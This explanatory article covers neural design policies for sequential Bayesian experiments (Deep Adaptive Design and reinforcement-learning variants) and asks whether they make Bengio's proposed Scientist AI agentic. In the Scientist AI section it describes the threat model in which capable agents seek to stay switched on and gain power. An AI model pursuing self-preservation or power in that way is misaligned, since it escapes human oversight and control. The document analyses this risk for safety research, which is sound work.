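# Policies trained to choose sequences of experiments, and whether they bring an agent into a non-agentic scientist AI

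## What does it mean to train a network to choose experiments, and why would that matter for safety?

A design policy is a rule that uses the results of earlier experiments in a series to pick the next one. In recent years, researchers have trained neural networks to do this. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method that much later work builds on, gives the example of a political opinion survey that uses a participant's answers to pick the next question. A participant who says she never votes, for instance, is not then asked five questions about how she chooses a candidate. In one of the paper's test problems, the experimenter has 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources, each emitting a signal that weakens with the square of the distance. Each measurement gives the sum of both signals at one spot. The experimenter has reason to measure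 again near a strong reading and to look elsewhere after a weak one.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) sets out the vocabulary of the field. The design, ξ, is the part of an experiment that the experimenter controls, such as the wording of a question or the position of a sensor. The outcome, y, is the result, such as an answer or a reading. The unknown quantity, θ, is what the experimenter wants to learn. In the search, θ is the coordinates of the two sources. The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over the possible values of θ before any data arrive. A model, p(y|θ,ξ), gives the probability of each outcome for each possible value of θ. When an outcome arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of θ by the probability of that outcome given that value, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior,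 p(θ|y,ξ), which serves as the prior for the next experiment. The history is the list of designs and outcomes so far.

### Expected information gain

To choose between designs, an experimenter needs a score for each one before running it. The usual score starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when a single value of θ has all the probability, and one bit when two values are equally likely. The information gain of an experiment is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the score averages this gain over the outcomes that the model predicts. That average is the expected information gain:

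I(ξ) = E[log p(y|θ,ξ) − log p(y|ξ)]

The E is an average over values of θ drawn from the prior and outcomes drawn from the model. The first term measures how well someone who knew θ could predict the outcome of design ξ, and the second measures how well someone could predict it from the prior alone. By Bayes' rule, the difference between them equals the average reduction in uncertainty about θ. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of noise. For example, if a survey participant is asked to flip a coin, the outcome is unpredictable, but knowing her opinions would not help predict it, so the two terms are equal and the expected gain is zero.

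Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a test points to the true one 90% of the time. Before the test, each result has probability 0.5. The test is right with probability 0.9, in which case the term inside the brackets is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85. It is wrong with probability 0.1, in which case the term is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. A perfect test would give 1 bit, and Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) point out in *Active Inference with People* that no experiment with a yes-or-no outcome can give more.

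Repeating the same test yields less information. After the first result the posterior is 90 to 10, and a second independent test has an expected gain of only about 0.21 bits. If the second result agrees with the first, the probability of the favoured hypothesis rises to almost 99%. If it disagrees, the experimenter returns to even odds and is less certain than she was before the second test. A single outcome can therefore have a negative gain, although the expected gain is never negative. The expected gains also add up, since 0.53 plus 0.21 is 0.74 bits, which is what the formula gives for the two tests treated as one experiment.

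All these numbers depend on the prior and the model. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a language model to play Twenty Questions, gives a clear example. "Is it a mammal?" is a strong question when the hidden answer could be any animal. Under a prior that contains only mammals, the same question scores about zero, even if the hidden animal is a lizard.

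### The conventional method and its cost

The conventional adaptive method repeats three steps. A computer updates the posterior with the latest outcome, searches for the design with the highest expected information gain under that posterior, and sends the design to whoever runs the experiment.

Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison built an adaptive trivia quiz and tested it in simulation and with human participants. Their program chose each question based on the answers so far and stopped once no remaining question was expected to provide enough information. It needed 30–40% fewer questions than a fixed quiz to measure how much a participant knew.

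For many problems, though, the loop is slow, and Foster and colleagues attribute the delay to two computations that must run while the experiment is paused. The first is computing the posterior, which cannot be done in advance because it depends on the experiment's outcomes. The second is searching for the next design. Scoring a single design requires averaging over many simulated outcomes, and for each outcome, p(y|ξ) is itself an average over many values of θ. With 10,000 simulated outcomes and 100 values of θ for each, one score takes a million evaluations of the model, and the search has to score many designs.

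On the hidden-source problem, a conventional method took 8,963 seconds, about two and a half hours, to make its 30 decisions. Foster and colleagues' trained network made the same number in roughly 0.05 seconds. Kriz and colleagues also report a speedup for language models. Their trained model needed 38.9 seconds for a game of Twenty Questions, while a method that computes information gains during play needed 2,376 seconds. A survey participant will not wait minutes for each question, but the conventional method can work live when the problem is small enough. Gautheron and colleagues ran the loop live by using fast approximations to the posterior and scoring a short list of questions.

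The trained networks choose experiments quickly because most of the computation is done during training. Training may be long and computationally intensive, but it happens once, before the first participant arrives, and each later decision needs only one pass through the network. Researchers call this amortization, by analogy with a firm that spreads the price of a purchase over years of use. It is most useful when the same kind of experiment will run many times, as with a survey. The drawback is reduced flexibility. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier networks of this type have no input through which an experimenter could supply new background knowledge, so they remain bound to the prior on which they were trained.

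### Fixed plans, greedy choices and look-ahead

The conventional loop was criticized as slow. It also chooses badly in some situations, because it scores each experiment as though it were the last.

A fixed plan sets the design of every experiment before any results come in. A greedy method uses earlier results but picks the experiment that is best by itself. A look-ahead method also accounts for how an experiment will help later ones. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, call both fixed plans and greedy methods suboptimal, because fixed plans ignore feedback and greedy methods ignore the rest of the series. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that greedy methods are still simple to implement and suit cases where the number of experiments is unknown.

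Foster and colleagues illustrate the weakness of greedy choices with the task of cutting a line from 0 to 1 twice so that the pieces are as even as possible. A greedy strategy, which considers only the next cut, starts at one half, and no second cut can then give three equal pieces. The best cuts are at one third and two thirds, but a greedy strategy rejects the first of these because it leaves two unequal pieces.

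Information can behave the same way. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability one half, and a clinic has two test kits. One is always right, and the other is faulty and gives random answers. Nobody knows which is which, but looking up the serial numbers would reveal it. There is time for only two steps. The lookup by itself gives no information about the disease, while a kit chosen at random has an expected gain of about 0.19 bits. A greedy rule therefore starts with a kit, and whatever it does next, its expected total is at most half a bit. A look-ahead rule starts with the lookup, then uses the good kit and gets the full bit. A fixed plan cannot match it, since the right second step depends on the result of the lookup.

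Planning a series of experiments by exhaustive search takes a lot of computation, because the computer must consider every outcome of the next experiment, every design that might follow each outcome, and so on through the series. If training instead scores a network on the information gained over the whole series, the network can learn to choose early experiments whose benefits come only later, and choosing them takes no more computation than choosing any others. The number of experiments in the series is called the horizon.

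### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

The word "policy" comes from the study of sequential decisions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, it means a rule that takes in what a system has observed and returns an action. A chess program's policy takes the position on the board and returns a move. A reward is a number that scores how things went, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many trial runs to make the expected total reward as high as possible. In a common version, the program plays thousands of games and an algorithm makes the moves that led to good results more likely next time. A move can become more likely even if it brings no immediate reward, as when a knight sacrifice leads to a win twenty moves later.

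For experiments, the history takes the place of the board, the next design is the move, and the information gained is the reward. Rainforth and colleagues draw this parallel and cite several groups that have trained design policies with reinforcement learning algorithms. Kriz and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding their language model for questions with a high expected information gain. The trial runs can take place entirely in simulation, so no real participant has to answer a question until training is over. A computer draws a value of θ from the prior, runs the policy to choose designs, generates outcomes from the model and scores the result.

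### The Scientist AI

The link with AI safety comes from a proposal to build powerful AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that highly capable systems which pursue goals are dangerous almost regardless of the goal, because staying switched on and gaining power help with nearly any aim. They propose instead a Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that explains data and estimates how probable a statement is. They want people to use it to speed up research, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since pursued the idea at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the part that makes predictions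 "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for what happens in the world after someone uses its predictions.

Science needs experiments as well as explanations, so the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues includes a component that suggests experiments. They claim that predictions alone can supply good experimental designs, without reinforcement learning agents. But the two kit tests and the line with two cuts show why a long series of experiments may require look-ahead, and a leading way to reduce the computation this takes is to train a policy on rewards summed over the series. The trained network alternates between observing and acting, and its behavior has been shaped by rewards that came several steps later in training, which is close to a textbook description of an agent. Bengio and colleagues define a policy as the strategy an agent uses to achieve its goals or maximize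 its rewards, but statisticians use "design policy" to mean only a function from histories to designs, so calling the network a policy doesn't establish whether it is an agent.

A serious argument against this concern is that the network's actions may only be positions for a sensor, and all its rewards may have come from a simulation with no connection to the outside world. Few people worry that a chess program will seize power, even though it also plans.

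If a Scientist AI also needs a network trained to choose its experiments, is that network the agent its designers meant to leave out? LawZero's 2026 safety argument does not settle this, because it covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues put any agency a larger system needs into separate code around the predictor, and they leave the safety of that code outside the scope of their paper. Trained design policies have been measured by themselves, but no Scientist AI with one attached is publicly known, so claims about the combination rest on argument.

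## How does Deep Adaptive Design train a policy, and how well does it work?

Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), a 2021 method by Foster and colleagues, trains a design policy entirely in simulation. It needs a prior, a model of the outcomes and the number of experiments in the series. The policy network's weights stay fixed after training.

### From designs to a policy

The conventional adaptive method searches for a new design before each experiment. DAD instead searches once, in advance, for a good policy, written π, which is a larger problem.

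A fixed plan is also a policy, but one that ignores the outcomes in the history. The conventional loop is a slow, greedy policy. A researcher could train a network to imitate the loop, but even a perfect imitation would be greedy. Foster and colleagues decided against this approach because every training example would require a full run of the loop.

The idea of a design policy is older than DAD. Rainforth and colleagues credit it to Huan and Marzouk, whose 2016 policies took the posterior as input, so a computer still had to update it after each experiment. DAD's network instead takes the raw list of designs and outcomes. In principle this loses no information, because that list determines the posterior for a given prior and model.

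### How the information adds up

Training a policy requires a way to score it. The obvious score is the sum of the expected information gains of all the experiments in the series. Calculating that sum directly would require computing a posterior after every simulated experiment, which is what makes the conventional method slow.

Foster and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the intermediate posteriors cancel out of the total information gain. If three experiments take the entropy from 5 bits to 4.5, then to 2 and finally to 1.5, the gains are 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5 bits. They sum to 3.5 bits, the starting entropy minus the final one, because each intermediate entropy is subtracted in one step and added in the next. The same holds for the average over all the histories that a policy could produce.

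Applying Bayes' rule to the difference between the start and the end gives the quantity that DAD aims to maximize:

I(π) = E[log p(h|θ,π) − log p(h|π)]

Here h is the complete history. The average is over values of θ drawn from the prior and the histories that the policy would produce under them. The formula has the same form as the one for a single experiment, with the whole history in place of the outcome. The first term is easy to calculate because DAD assumes that, for a known θ, the outcome of one experiment doesn't affect the outcome of another. The probability of the history is then the product of the individual outcome probabilities, which the model supplies.

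Because the score covers the whole series, it rewards look-ahead without a separate planning step.

### A score with a ceiling

The second term, p(h|π), is harder. It is the probability of the history averaged over every value of θ that the prior allows, and for most models nobody can compute that average exactly. DAD uses a sample instead. In a simulated series, the computer already has the value θ₀ that generated the outcomes. It draws L other values from the prior and works out how probable the same history would have been under each of them. The score of the history is then

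log [ p(h|θ₀,π) / average of p(h|θ,π) over θ₀ and the L other values ]

Foster and colleagues call the expected value of this score the sequential prior contrastive estimation bound, or sPCE.

Suppose an observer has a list of L+1 candidate values, one of which is the true value, and considers them equally likely before seeing the history. The score equals log(L+1) plus the logarithm of the probability that this observer would give to the true value after seeing the history. Since a probability is at most 1, its logarithm is at most 0, so the score cannot exceed log(L+1).

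For example, suppose a history has a probability of 0.02 under the true value and an average probability of 0.0001 under the prior. The exact information is the logarithm of 0.02/0.0001, or about 5.30 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) With 99 other values that give the history an average probability of 0.0001, the score is only 4.20, and no history could score more than log(100), or about 4.61. With 9,999 such values, the score rises to 5.28.

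Foster and colleagues prove that, on average, sPCE never exceeds the true expected information gain, that it rises as L grows, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/L. They also define a matching upper bound, which leaves θ₀ out of the average. Apart from sampling error, the true value lies between the two bounds, so researchers can report both.

Because of the ceiling, training increases a capped proxy for information. For the hidden-source problem, Foster and colleagues trained with 2,000 comparison values, which caps the score at about 7.6 nats. Once the history distinguishes the true locations from those 2,000 values, extra precision barely changes the score. Training therefore puts more weight on improving simulated searches that go badly than on refining those that already go well. The trained network still scored about 10.9 nats, above the training cap, when Foster and colleagues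 tested it with 500,000 comparison values, which raises the cap to about 13.1 nats.

### The training loop

Training repeats the following procedure many times:

1. A computer draws a true value θ₀ from the prior and starts an empty history.
2. The network takes in the history and returns a design. The model generates an outcome for that design under θ₀, and the computer adds the pair to the history.
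3. When the history contains the full number of experiments, the computer draws the comparison values and calculates the score.
4. An optimizer adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the average score.

The computer never calculates a posterior. The score uses the true value θ₀, which is known only because the experiment is simulated. In a real experiment θ₀ is unknown, so the network receives no score and its weights do not change.

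For the hidden-source problem, Foster and colleagues adjusted the policy 50,000 times, averaging each adjustment over 2,000 simulated searches. That comes to about 100 million searches, or 3 billion simulated measurements.

Training requires knowing which way to change each weight to improve the final score. When the outcome is a continuous quantity such as a signal reading, the computer draws the random noise separately and then calculates the reading from θ₀, the design and the noise. For any given noise, the reading is a smooth function of the sensor's position, so standard software can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the score, including all the indirect effects. A changed weight moves the first sensor position, which changes the first reading, which changes the second position, and so on up to the thirtieth. Training can therefore change an early design because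 of its effect on much later measurements.

This calculation fails for yes-or-no answers because they jump from one value to the other, so DAD uses the score-function gradient for them, an estimate also common in reinforcement learning. Ten yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so Foster and colleagues could check the estimate against a sum over all of them. The networks trained with the two methods performed about equally well, at 4.04 and 4.07 nats. The number of sequences passes a million with 20 questions, and it grows even faster when each question has more possible answers.

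### Why the order of the history does not matter

An experimenter who measures at point A and then at point B reaches the same posterior as if they had measured at B first, provided each point gives the same reading. The experimenter computes the posterior by multiplying the prior by one probability for each experiment, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Since the number of remaining experiments is also the same, so is the best next design. Foster and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last experiment.

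In Deep Adaptive Design's policy network, an encoder turns each design and its outcome into a list of 16 numbers. The network adds up these lists, and a second part, the emitter, turns the sum into the next design. The order of the measurements therefore doesn't affect the next design, and the sum is still only 16 numbers long after 12 measurements.

A network without this structure would have to learn from examples that the order of measurements doesn't matter, and 30 measurements have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders. The sum also has the same number of entries however long the history is, so the same weights work at the third step and at the twentieth. This keeps the network small, with about 5,200 adjustable numbers for the hidden-source problem, based on the layer sizes that Foster and colleagues list.

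### Three simulated experiments

Foster and colleagues tested DAD on three problems. The table shows the information gathered, in nats, and the time needed to choose all the designs in one run. The information figures for the first two problems are lower bounds. In the first and third rows, the slow adaptive method is a general-purpose version of the conventional loop. In the second row, it is a program called Badapted, which is partly customized for the problem.

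| Problem | DAD | Fixed plan | Slow adaptive method | Time, DAD | Time, slow method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location finding, 30 measurements | 10.93 | 8.84 | 8.78 | 0.05 s | 8,963 s |
| Temporal discounting, 20 questions | 5.02 | 2.52 | 4.45 | 0.09 s | 25 s |
| Death process, 4 observations | 2.11 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 0.005 s | 1,935 s |

Every test was simulated, with no real participants. Each simulation drew the true parameter values from the prior and generated outcomes from the same model used to train the network. The results therefore show how well the method works when the model is correct.

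#### Location finding

In the run that Foster and colleagues plot for the problem with two hidden sources, the network first places its measurements along a spiral. After a strong reading, it takes several measurements close together near that spot. The network learned this strategy in training because simulated searches that followed it scored well. The fixed plan, by contrast, spreads its 30 positions evenly over the area.

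Measuring at random positions gathers 8.30 nats, so careful planning without feedback adds only about half a nat. Using the feedback adds at least another 2 nats, based on the lower bound for DAD and the upper bound for the fixed plan. An extra 2 nats shrinks the set of plausible source locations roughly sevenfold. DAD's true figure could be as high as 12.38 nats, its upper bound.

Sixteen networks trained from different random starting points performed similarly, with an average lower bound of 10.91 and a standard error of 0.014. The network was trained to make 30 measurements, but it also gathered more information than the alternatives when it made a different number.

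The slow adaptive method did no better than a fixed plan, despite its far longer computation. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) examined the same kind of failure on a version of the problem with ten measurements. After a weak reading at the centre, the sources could be almost anywhere except near the centre. The slow method approximated the posterior with a simple distribution that could not represent this shape, so it chose its next measurement using a wrong estimate of where the sources might be. DAD's lead over the slow method is therefore partly due to this poor approximation, and it does not show how DAD would compare with a greedy method that had the correct posterior.

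#### Temporal discounting

Temporal discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. In each experiment, a participant answers a question of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", and the design is the choice of R and D. The two unknowns in the model are how steeply the participant discounts the future and how consistently she answers. At the median discount rate under the prior, £100 in 70 days is worth about £50 today.

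A question is uninformative if the answer is obvious, such as a choice between £5 today and £100 tomorrow. DAD's network quickly settles on pairs of offers that the simulated participant finds almost equally attractive. Badapted does the same, but DAD gathered about half a nat more information. Foster and colleagues also ran two procedures from the psychology literature. An adaptive one designed for this kind of question gathered 3.50 nats, and a fixed questionnaire written by hand gathered 1.86.

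Speed matters less here than in location finding, because Badapted needed about 25 seconds for 20 questions, and many participants would accept a wait of a little over a second for each. DAD also beat Badapted, a program built partly for this problem, which is stronger evidence for DAD than its speed.

#### The death process

In this model from epidemiology, healthy individuals become infected at an unknown rate, and the experimenter chooses when to count the infected. Each of the four observations uses a new group of 50. Counting too early, when almost nobody is infected, or too late, when almost everybody is, gives little information about the rate.

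DAD gathered about 0.09 nats more information than a fixed plan, a small but statistically clear difference. It gathered 0.04 nats more than the slow adaptive method, but that gap is about as large as the standard error of the slow method's result, so the two may be equally good. Foster and colleagues also ran a third adaptive method, SeqBED, which took about seven hours for one simulated series. DAD gathered 1.78 nats on that series and SeqBED 1.59, but one run is not enough to rank them.

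The benefit of adapting therefore varies widely between problems. In location finding, one strong reading changes where every later measurement should go. In the death process, a good set of observation times works fairly well for most infection rates, so there is less to gain from adjusting the times in response to outcomes.

### Two examples of look-ahead

DAD can outperform greedy methods by avoiding errors in the posterior or by looking ahead. Foster and colleagues suggest that both contribute, but isolating the effect of look-ahead requires simpler problems.

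The effect is easy to calculate for the line with two cuts. Suppose a point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An experimenter makes two cuts and learns which segment contains the point only after making both. A greedy rule makes the first cut at one half, which is worth 1 bit. The second cut can then split only one of the halves. The point lies in that half with probability 0.5, so the second cut adds 0.5 bits, for a total of 1.5 bits.

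Breakpoints at one third and two thirds do better. The first, at one third, yields only 0.918 bits because its two sides are not equally likely to contain the point. The longer piece, on the right, contains the point with probability 2/3, and the breakpoint at two thirds cuts that piece in half. This adds 0.667 bits, for a total of 1.585. The look-ahead plan gets 0.08 bits less from the first breakpoint but 0.17 more from the second.

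Looking ahead helps here only because the readings are delayed. If the experimenter learned the result of the first breakpoint before placing the second, she could halve the interval twice and get 2 bits, the most that two yes-or-no answers can give. Greedy choice would then be optimal, so looking ahead isn't always useful in a problem with several steps.

The other example comes from a trained network. Foster and colleagues reduced location finding to one source on a line and two measurements, with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0. This problem is small enough that numerical integration over a fine grid of positions gives the best greedy choice almost exactly. The greedy rule measures first at 0, where the source is most likely to be. A reading there indicates how far away the source is but not on which side, so the rule then measures on the left or the right with equal probability.

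DAD's network makes its first measurement near −0.4 and its second further to the right. About 66% of the prior probability lies to the right of −0.4, so the second measurement is more likely to be on the correct side. The first measurement yields less information than one at 0 would, but the two together yield more than the greedy pair. The greedy rule had an accurate posterior in this test, so a poor approximation cannot explain its worse result. The two-measurement test is therefore better evidence of look-ahead than DAD's much larger lead in the test with 30 measurements.

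It is unclear how much look-ahead contributes over 30 measurements, because Foster and colleagues computed the exact greedy rule only for the problem with two measurements. They say even that required an extremely large amount of computation.

### Limits of the method

DAD works only if a computer can calculate the probability of each outcome from a formula, but many scientific models are simulators that generate outcomes without giving their probabilities. The method also assumes that, given θ, one experiment does not affect the outcome of another, which rules out many processes that unfold over time. The designs must be continuous, like a position or a waiting time, because the optimizer makes small changes to them. Gautheron and colleagues mention this as a possible problem for experiments whose designs come from a list, although they point to related work on tests with a fixed bank of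 questions.

After training, the network still depends on the prior it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues tried to give a DAD network extra knowledge by adding old data to its history. In their test, a simulated respondent compares ten pairs of baskets of goods, and the aim is to infer her preferences. Without extra data, DAD gathered 11.52 nats of information. With the record of one earlier respondent with similar preferences, it gathered 7.38, and with five such records 5.16, both less than the 9.05 gathered by choosing the baskets at random.

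Useful data thus made the network worse than chance. Records from respondents with unrelated preferences reduced its performance by about as much, which suggests that the network was not using the content of the records. This is probably because every history in training came from a single respondent and contained at most ten comparisons, so the records produced sums of encoded pairs that the emitter had never received in training. The hidden-source network coped with other numbers of measurements, but those measurements all concerned the same two sources.

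### Implicit Deep Adaptive Design

Later in 2021, Ivanova and colleagues introduced implicit DAD, which, unlike DAD, works without a formula for the probabilities and when experiments aren't independent. It requires only a simulator whose outcomes change smoothly with the design.

It replaces the missing probabilities with a second neural network, the critic. The critic takes a complete history and a candidate value of θ and returns a number that should be higher the better they fit together. The two networks are trained together, so the critic gets better at telling the true value from other candidates while the design network gets better at producing histories that make the true value easier to identify. One version of the training score has the same upper limit as sPCE, log(L+1), while another has no limit but fluctuates more and is harder to optimize. After training, researchers can also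 use the critic to approximate the posterior, which requires a separate method in the original DAD.

Ivanova and colleagues generalized Theorem 1 to experiments that influence each other. The order of such experiments matters, so they replaced the sum with a network that processes the history in sequence. For independent experiments they kept the sum but added attention, which lets the encoding of one experiment depend on the others. Attention in both networks raised the information gathered from 7.14 to 7.75 nats on a search with ten measurements.

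DAD itself gathered 7.97 nats on that search, so implicit DAD lost little by working without the formula. The best fixed plan gathered 5.55 nats. When both sources were hidden in a ten-dimensional space, all the methods did poorly. DAD gathered 0.94 nats, implicit DAD 0.87 and the fixed plan 0.80, so most of the benefit of adapting disappeared.

The other tests are closer to real applications. In one, five patients receive a drug one after another, and the network chooses when to take a blood sample from each. If the first sample suggests that the drug leaves the body quickly, the network schedules the second patient's sample earlier. It samples the third near the peak concentration and the last two within about half an hour of the dose, to measure how fast the body absorbs the drug. When Ivanova and colleagues used the capped score, the network gathered an amount of information statistically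 indistinguishable from DAD's.

They also simulated an epidemic in which people catch an infection and recover, with five chances to count the infected. DAD cannot handle this model. Implicit DAD gathered 3.92 nats of information, the best fixed plan 3.75 and equally spaced counts 2.67. These numbers are less certain than the others because, without a formula, measuring the information also depends on a critic, and a poor critic underestimates it. Most of the improvement over equal spacing came from planning the times well, and adapting them added relatively little.

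Implicit DAD still requires continuous designs. Training took one to three hours on a graphics processor for a typical problem, while each set of ten decisions took less than 0.02 seconds.

### How the 2021 results compare now

DAD no longer has the highest score on its best-known test, the search with two sources and 30 measurements. Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues (2025) collected published results for this test in *JADAI*. DAD scores 10.97 nats, two reinforcement learning methods from 2022 and 2023 score 11.73 and 12.31, and the paper's own method scores 12.82. They scored the policies with a million comparison values, which limits the measurable score to about 13.8, only one nat above the best result. *Step-DAD* (2025), which keeps adjusting the network during the experiment, and *ALINE* (2025), which trains a network for inference together with the policy, also report higher scores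 than DAD on versions of the search.

In a search with only ten measurements, DAD still leads with 7.97 nats, compared with at most 6.74 for the method of Bracher and colleagues. The ceiling on DAD's training score may partly explain why it falls behind in longer searches, which can gather far more information than the score can measure.

Bracher and colleagues say location finding needs only a simple policy. Comparing baskets needs a more complex one, because the two baskets in an informative pair must be neither too similar nor too different. DAD scores 10.77 nats on that problem and their method scores 14.85, a wider gap than in location finding. The spiral search is therefore an early result on a fairly easy problem, and trained policies can probably now do more than that result shows.

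DAD's formulation has held up better than its scores. Bracher et al. and Zhao et al. still use sPCE to compare policies, and Kriz et al. start from the same objective in their work on language models.

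## Is this reinforcement learning under another name?

DAD's training looks like reinforcement learning, but Foster and colleagues describe the method as distinct from it. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid using reinforcement learning agents. If DAD counts as something else, a trained design policy could technically meet that condition.

### The same problem as a decision process

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a transition rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards.

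Huan and Marzouk formulated experimental design this way in 2016, with the posterior as the state. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for policies that take the raw history as input.

| Decision process | Chess | Series of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position on the board | History of designs and outcomes |
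| Action | Move | Next design |
| Transition | The opponent replies | The simulator generates an outcome, which joins the history |
| Reward | 1 for a win, 0 otherwise | Information gained from the latest experiment |
| Return | Result of the game | Total information gained |
| Episode | One game | One simulated series |

A history grows with every experiment, so it is awkward to use as a state. The sum of encoded pairs in DAD's network is a compact substitute. Each new sum is the old one plus the latest encoded pair, so the policy needs only the current sum. Blau and colleagues point out that this gives the problem a Markov structure.

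### A reward for each experiment

Blau and colleagues split sPCE, DAD's training score, into one part per experiment and use these parts as rewards. The more obvious reward, the fall in entropy, would require the posterior calculations that DAD avoids.

The split is easiest to follow with the observer from the previous section, who has a list of candidate values and knows that one of them is true. Let w_t be the probability that this observer gives to the true value after t experiments. The reward for experiment t is then

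r_t = log w_t − log w_{t−1}

Suppose the list has four candidates, and the observer starts by giving the true one a probability of 0.25. Three experiments change this to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.8. The rewards are 1 bit, −0.32 bits and 1 bit. The second is negative because that outcome happened to lower the true candidate's probability. The rewards sum to 1.68 bits, which is log₂(0.8/0.25), since the intermediate probabilities cancel.

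Blau and colleagues prove that the expected return equals sPCE when the discount factor, γ, is 1, meaning that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually set γ below 1, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit that runs the main design methods under common conditions, gives 0.9 as the default for Blau and colleagues' method. At that value, information gained ten experiments from now counts for about a third as much as information gained now. DAD weights all experiments equally, so the method called reinforcement learning may look ahead less than DAD does.

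A simpler scheme gives the whole score after the last experiment and nothing before. It has the same optimum, but a single final reward gives the algorithm little information about which of 30 measurements contributed to the score. On location finding, Blau and colleagues' policy gathered 9.79 nats with this scheme and 11.73 with a reward for each experiment.

### A hidden value in every episode

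The rewards depend on the true θ, which the policy never receives. Blau and colleagues therefore use a variant called a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, in which the computer draws a new θ for each episode.

The positions of the two sources are drawn anew for each episode, so the policy scores well only if it works out from the readings where they are. If the positions were always the same, the network could learn to measure there immediately. After training, the weights no longer change, but the policy can still adapt to a source it has never encountered, using only its history of measurements in that episode.

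### Why researchers used reinforcement learning algorithms

Blau and colleagues give three reasons for replacing DAD's training method. DAD works only with continuous designs, and it needs a model whose outcome probabilities change smoothly with the design. It also always returns the same design for a given history and improves by small steps, so it can settle on a mediocre strategy without trying a very different one. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add randomness to the policy's choices during training so that it can find better strategies.

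Blau and colleagues chose REDQ, an algorithm that trains several value networks alongside the policy. Each network estimates the total future reward for choosing a given design in a given state. REDQ then shifts the policy towards designs with high estimates, without needing the simulator's gradients.

They tested discrete designs on a problem from ecology. The experimenter chooses how many prey animals to place with a predator and counts how many it eats in 24 hours, to learn how the predator hunts. Over ten experiments, the trained policy gathered 4.46 nats of information, random choice 3.92 and the best greedy method 4.52. The difference between the policy and the greedy method is within the margin of error. The policy took 0.0015 seconds to choose a design and the greedy method took 81 seconds, so on this problem training made choosing designs much faster but showed no sign of a gain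 from look-ahead.

To test the claim about simulators, Blau and colleagues switched off the calculation of slopes in the problem of comparing baskets of goods. Their policy performed almost exactly as before, but DAD could not run.

*Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) introduced RL-DAD, which needs only a program that returns an outcome for each design. It doesn't require a formula for the outcome probabilities or a smooth simulator. As in implicit DAD, a second network learns to score how well a history fits a candidate θ, and the reward after each experiment is the rise in that score. On three test problems, RL-DAD performed nearly as well as methods that require a formula or a smooth simulator. Its reward is less dependable than sPCE because the network that supplies it is still learning while the policy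 trains.

Another line of work stayed closer to Huan and Marzouk's approach. In *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, Shen and Huan (2021) trained their policy with a policy gradient, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods that adjust a policy's weights directly. Their method still computes posteriors, which Blau and colleagues describe as approximations on a grid. In *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Dong and Huan (2023) replaced these posteriors with a learned approximation and extended the approach to other aims, such as telling rival models apart.

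### DAD and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Blau and colleagues compared DAD with reinforcement learning, and so did Kerrigan and colleagues. The second group gave every method 12 hours of training on the same hardware and, where possible, the same type of policy network. They replaced REDQ with a related algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic. The figures are lower bounds on the information gathered, in nats.

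| Problem | DAD, 2022 | Reinforcement learning, 2022 | DAD, 2026 | Reinforcement learning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location finding, 30 measurements | 10.97 | 11.73 | 14.33 | 12.19 |
| Comparing baskets, 10 questions | 10.77 | 13.97 | 12.64 | 14.94 |
| Temporal discounting, 20 questions | – | – | 4.81 | 4.23 |
| Blood samples, 10 patients | – | – | 4.08 | 4.01 |

The 2022 result for location finding was not decisive, because the upper bounds for the two methods were almost equal, at about 12.4 nats. In 2026 the order reversed and DAD came out ahead, probably because of a change to the network. With the type of network that Foster and colleagues first used, Kerrigan and colleagues found that the two methods tied at about 12.05 nats. When they added an input for the network's position in the series of experiments, DAD rose to 15.42 nats, while the reinforcement learning policy stayed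 at about 12.

They explain the improvement with a general result about Markov decision processes. When the number of steps is fixed, the best action usually depends on how many remain. A risky measurement far from the others may be worth making with 20 experiments left but not with one. The theory of reinforcement learning therefore explains how to improve DAD, however DAD adjusts its weights.

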